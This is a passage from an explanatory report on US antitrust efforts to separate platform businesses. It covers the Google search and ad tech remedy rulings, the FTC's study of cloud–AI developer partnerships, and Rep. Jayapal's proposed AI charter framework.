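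The U.S. Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, which does not appear to have voted on it. It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Why a judge let Google keep Chrome

A law can require separation of every company that meets its test, but a judge in an antitrust case can only remedy a violation proved against a particular company, so a breakup is harder to obtain in court.

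In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search, chiefly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to leave open the option of ordering a sale of Android later. He refused both requests on September 2, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains.

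Mehta would force Google to sell a business only with proof that the business had a significant causal connection to Google's monopoly and that the sale was necessary to repair the harm. Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* reports that he found neither for Chrome. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the plaintiffs had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome or Android "to effect any illegal restraints".

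AI also affected the decision. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but by the time of the remedies ruling, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to search for. But he found that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines and that no rival had taken market share from Google. He therefore treated AI as a possible source of competition, which he did not want to disrupt or let Google capture.

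The judge banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and other products, including its Gemini chatbot app. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Google Dodges Breakup In Landmark Antitrust Ruling Over Its Search Engine*). Google can still pay for placement. Both sides reportedly appealed in early 2026.

The case did not directly test Khan's proposal to separate Google's search engine from services such as restaurant reviews, because nobody asked Mehta to order that. Several states had complained about Google's treatment of specialized search sites like Yelp, but Mehta rejected that claim before trial because they had not shown harm to competition in the markets at issue.

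### The advertising exchange

The second Google case was much closer to Khan's concern. Websites use a program called an ad server to manage their advertising space, and an exchange to auction it to advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in eastern Virginia, ruled that Google had unlawfully tied the two. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes how Google also wrote auction policies that favored its own business over rival exchanges.

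The Justice Department and 17 states asked for three structural remedies, under which Google would sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema rejected all three in a two-page order on September 2, 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). The court unsealed her full opinion about two weeks later. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* said the opinion highlighted the legal and practical difficulties of breaking up technology companies.

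During the trial, Digiday reported, Brinkema had doubted that AdX had a credible buyer, since a company like Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. She also thought that the market was changing too fast for anyone to predict it three to five years ahead, and that an appeal would probably delay a sale for years. A Justice Department lawyer conceded in closing arguments that the government had not identified a buyer. The department had argued in a filing that advances in AI would probably strengthen Google's advantages, so a changing market was no reason to wait.

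Brinkema instead ordered changes in conduct, including closer integration between Google's products and those of its rivals. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief", while Montoya thinks it will change very little. The order's effect will depend largely on whether anyone can tell when Google makes a rival's connection work slightly worse than its own. The department left open the possibility of appealing, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has sought to appeal the finding that it broke the law, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026).

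Khan would put the burden of proof on the platform. In both Google cases, the government had to justify a breakup and failed to do so, even after proving that Google had acted illegally.

### The case against Amazon

The government has also failed to break up Facebook's parent company, Meta. In November 2025 a judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, two of the mergers on Warren's list.

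The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, when Khan chaired the agency, and the case was still awaiting trial in September 2026. They allege that Amazon punishes merchants who offer lower prices on other sites, effectively requires merchants to buy its delivery service to qualify for its Prime subscription program, and favors its own products in search results. The plaintiffs left room for structural relief but did not specifically ask the court to separate Amazon's marketplace from its retail business.

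## How did Khan's FTC apply the idea to cloud and AI companies?

Under Khan, the FTC never tried to separate a cloud business from an AI business. It sued to stop a chip merger, wrote platform conflicts of interest into its merger guidelines, and studied the largest partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, which rent out computing power. The study found some of the conditions Khan had warned about in 2019, but she left office three days after the agency published it.

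### Cloud and AI in the 2019 article

Khan had written little about cloud computing or AI. Her main AI example was Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon ran the assistant and sold its own speakers, while other companies made Alexa devices and apps. Amazon therefore ran a platform and competed with companies that used it, as it did in its marketplace, and people's spoken requests gave it another source of data. Khan also mentioned the large platforms' purchases of AI companies.

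Khan discussed Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for other reasons. So many companies rely on it that one failure can disrupt many services at once, and its profits can pay for Amazon's entry into new markets. She conceded that separation alone would not fix the first problem, because an independent AWS would still be a single company on which many others relied. She also conceded that stopping Amazon from financing one business with another might require a different split. If Amazon sold its private labels, for example, it could still spend AWS's profits on everything else.

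### Nvidia, Arm and the merger guidelines

In December 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from buying Arm for $40 billion. Arm licenses processor designs to many chip companies, including Nvidia's competitors. The FTC alleged that Nvidia could use Arm to hold back rivals in chips for cloud servers, networking equipment and driver-assistance systems. It also alleged that Nvidia would gain access to the confidential product information that licensees gave Arm to get technical help.

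Khan would call the first danger discrimination and the second information appropriation. But the case did not depend on her theory. All four commissioners, including two Republicans, voted to sue under ordinary merger law, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022. This was the closest Khan's FTC came to structural separation in AI, though it prevented a merger rather than breaking up an existing company.

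In September 2021 the agency also published a study, begun under Khan's predecessor, of smaller acquisitions that five large technology companies had not been required to report in advance. The FTC's later staff report on AI, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), gives the number as 616. Khan said that loopholes might be letting deals "fly under the radar".

In March 2023 the FTC asked the public for comments on the cloud business, including how much parts of the economy relied on a few providers. Some commenters complained about egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out of a provider's cloud. The FTC summarized the comments that November, but the inquiry did not lead to a rule.

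The FTC and the Justice Department issued new merger guidelines in December 2023. In a passage that closely resembles Khan's article, the agencies wrote that a platform operator that also competes on the platform has a "conflict of interest" and, after buying one of the competing products, may promote that product even if it is inferior. The guidelines explain how the agencies assess mergers, and courts do not have to follow them. The guidelines could have helped the FTC challenge a cloud company's purchase of an AI developer, but not AI models that a cloud company had built itself, such as Google's Gemini.

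In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering its cloud services, software licensing, security products and AI. Khan left the FTC before the investigation led to a case.

### What the cloud companies got for their money

In January 2024 the commissioners voted to study three partnerships under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, according to public reports. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion, bringing the total for all three partnerships to $24.3 billion.

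The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the agency published the staff's findings on January 17, 2025. To protect trade secrets, staff often wrote only that "at least one" company had done something. This makes it difficult to compare the three partnerships or tell how common a practice was.

The cloud companies received shares in the AI developers or rights to part of the developers' profits. Press reports described Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic as non-voting, and put the cap on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI at $92 billion. The cloud companies also reportedly received part of the developers' revenue, including revenue from services the developers sold directly.

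These stakes complicate Khan's argument. Amazon profits when Anthropic does well, so it has a reason to treat Anthropic better than a merchant who sells water filters, in whose business it owns no stake. The developers most exposed to discrimination are those in which the provider has not invested. FTC staff wrote that a provider might limit these developers' access to computing power. Partners also face some risk, because all three providers build their own AI models. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

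Some agreements gave the cloud provider influence over the AI developer, and at least one provider received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Railroads once controlled coal companies this way, but FTC staff did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

Other terms restricted what the developers could do with rival clouds. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, and could not reserve a substantially better model for its direct customers. Terms like these discriminate by contract, and rival cloud companies are the most likely to suffer. Khan had anticipated this problem when she argued that separation should come with a duty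 to treat everyone equally.

The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google. FTC staff called this "circular spending". Amazon could get its first $4 billion back as cloud revenue and keep its shares in Anthropic, although it still had to pay to provide the service. One provider noted internally that it risked little by building equipment for its partner, because it could use or resell the capacity if the partner ran out of money.

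A spending commitment matters to Khan's argument because a developer bound by one is less able to leave a provider that treats it badly, though the commitment itself is neither discrimination nor appropriation.

### What the cloud companies learned

The study's strongest evidence is about how information passed between partners. At least one provider could see how many customers its partner had, and one tracked its partner's weekly revenue. In at least one partnership, employees moved between the companies and worked on each other's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property.

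At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the provider's own model was competitive. A respondent wrote of the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. These concerns are close to Khan's about Amazon's use of merchants' data, but the information involved was far more valuable than sales figures for a product such as a water filter.

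The difference is that the developers had agreed to share much of it and received a great deal in return. They got engineering help, access to the providers' business customers, and discounts on computing power, some much larger than certain advertised discounts. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off some AI equipment for a three-year commitment. Staff did not know how the developers' discounts compared with those other large customers negotiated privately.

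The documents show that providers had access to sensitive information and that at least one planned to use it in a competing product. They do not show that a provider broke its agreement or that a developer lost customers as a result. Staff did not determine whether anyone had acted illegally.

### What staff thought might happen

The fifth section of the staff report covered possible effects on competition. Staff thought the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change providers, and help the providers build competing products.

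FTC staff had some evidence for the first concern. In 2023 developers reported waiting months for AI chips on the major clouds, and one provider admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. But demand exceeded supply everywhere, so some developers would not have gotten chips even if no provider had favored a partner. Staff did not identify a case in which a provider turned away a developer to protect its investment.

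The evidence on switching clouds was more concrete. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips but do not sell them, and software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and a change to its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later.

In discussing engineers, FTC staff pointed to three 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the heads of the AI start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively. Inflection's chief executive went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. A rule limiting who may own an AI developer would not necessarily stop a cloud company from hiring the developer's leaders and licensing its technology.

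The two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from the section on possible effects. Andrew Ferguson advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study of five companies, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He noted that staff had called an analysis of competition "beyond the scope" of their work.

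But Ferguson also wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies, and that the FTC should make sure they did not weaken that challenge by controlling AI developers. Melissa Holyoak joined his dissent. In her own *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she wrote that the study left "no doubt" that the three cloud companies had significant roles in AI, and suggested looking next at whether agreements between such companies could restrict speech.

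Their objection is fair for the predictions, because staff had no information from the start-ups and rival cloud providers that the partnerships might have harmed. It does not weaken the findings about the contracts, and both commissioners considered those findings valuable.

### Would the partnerships meet Khan's test?

FTC staff did not ask whether the cloud companies were gatekeepers with lasting dominance, as Khan's test requires. The answer depends on which of a company's services one considers.

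A catalog of AI models for business customers, such as Amazon's Bedrock, is a platform in Khan's sense. Amazon offers its own Nova models there alongside Anthropic's Claude. But Anthropic and OpenAI also sell directly to customers, so losing a place in one catalog would probably hurt them less than losing access to Amazon's marketplace would hurt a merchant who relies on it.

Computing power is much harder to do without. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training the newest models cost close to $1 billion and expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion within two years. Few companies can supply computing on that scale, but there are at least three, and the largest developers have become better able to make them compete for business since the FTC's study.

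OpenAI is the clearest example. Microsoft stopped being its exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon a few days later, and in April 2026 it won the right to sell all its products through any cloud. Anthropic now uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In October 2025 it arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and in November it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

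Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers also overlap more than they used to. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganization in October 2025, just above the 25% that Jerrold Nadler's version of the 2021 separation bill treated as control, though later fundraising has probably diluted that stake. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Each developer now depends less on a single cloud company, but the same few companies have a financial interest in both developers.

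On these facts, no single cloud provider looks like a gatekeeper for OpenAI or Anthropic. A small developer that cannot sign a multibillion-dollar contract may be in a much weaker position. The providers' advantages seem likely to last. Microsoft spent $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI, and a newcomer would have to spend on a similar scale. Those costs help keep newcomers out, but they do not stop a customer from moving between the large providers. To apply Khan's test properly, the FTC would have had to ask smaller developers how easily they could switch, but it collected information only from the five partners.

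### The FTC under Ferguson

Ferguson became chair on January 20, 2025. He kept the 2023 merger guidelines in force, and Bloomberg reported in March that the Microsoft investigation was continuing. The agency does not appear to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority had already opened and closed merger inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

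By the fall of 2026 the FTC's most visible work on AI was about consumer protection. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, according to the *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. The administration has resisted the request, calling it "moat-digging," which means building defenses against competitors.

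### A proposal to separate AI from the cloud

The most direct attempt to extend separation to AI comes from Pramila Jayapal, who sponsored the 2021 bill. On October 1, 2026, she released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to hold a federal charter. She modeled it partly on national bank charters, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). She has not yet introduced it as a bill.

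Under Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. She wants to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Chartered companies also could not run search engines or social networks, or own businesses in fields such as retail and banking. The framework would prohibit shared executive boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals, so it would cover several of the arrangements that FTC staff had described.

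On December 1, 2026, an interviewer asked Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, whether AWS would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). Google would presumably face the same choice between its cloud and Gemini, and Gemini's owner could not also run Google Search.

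Jayapal's proposal would apply the separation rule to every AI company, whereas Khan would separate a company only after finding that it was a lasting bottleneck. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argued that her proposal would end the large technology companies' dominance of AI and let "alternative responsible AI models" emerge.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its limits would apply to companies with different structures. For example, if a data center that a developer built for its own use counted as infrastructure, OpenAI could not own one and would have to keep renting from the companies the proposal is meant to free it from.

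Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to the framework yet, but the FTC study suggests what one would contain. The cloud companies were by far the largest sources of money and computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a ban on cross-equity stakes would cut off the money. At least one company wrote in internal documents that it believed few developers could advance beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing power to stay ahead. Developers and providers also designed chips together, and one participant estimated that this had given the provider more performance for its money. Supporters could answer that separate companies can still sign contracts to share designs. But the companies in the FTC study were already separate in this sense, and the findings on exclusivity and shared information suggest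 that contracts can recreate much of the original problem.

Elizabeth Warren raised the possibility of breaking up Nvidia, telling CNBC, "Maybe we'd like to see these guys broken up" (quoted in The News International's *Could Nvidia be broken up?*, 2026). She said this when Nvidia's chief executive was about to testify to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, and she did not say which businesses she would separate.

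### Khan since leaving office

Khan has continued to criticize large technology companies. In a New York Times essay in February 2025, she argued that the success of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek showed that a lack of competition had left the American industry vulnerable. In September 2026, she called on the government to enforce existing laws against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

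Later that month, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Khan rejected it in an October 4 television interview, summarized in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She said that social media companies had made similar promises a decade earlier and that self-regulation had failed. She was also skeptical of the FTC's new investigation of AI companies, because the agency's chair had said that President Trump decides what it does.

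Khan said that "Congress needs to legislate" and cited railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as risky technologies that the country had learned to govern. In 2019 she had used railroads as a precedent for separating businesses, but this time she was talking about safety. ABC News does not report her calling for cloud companies to give up their AI businesses.
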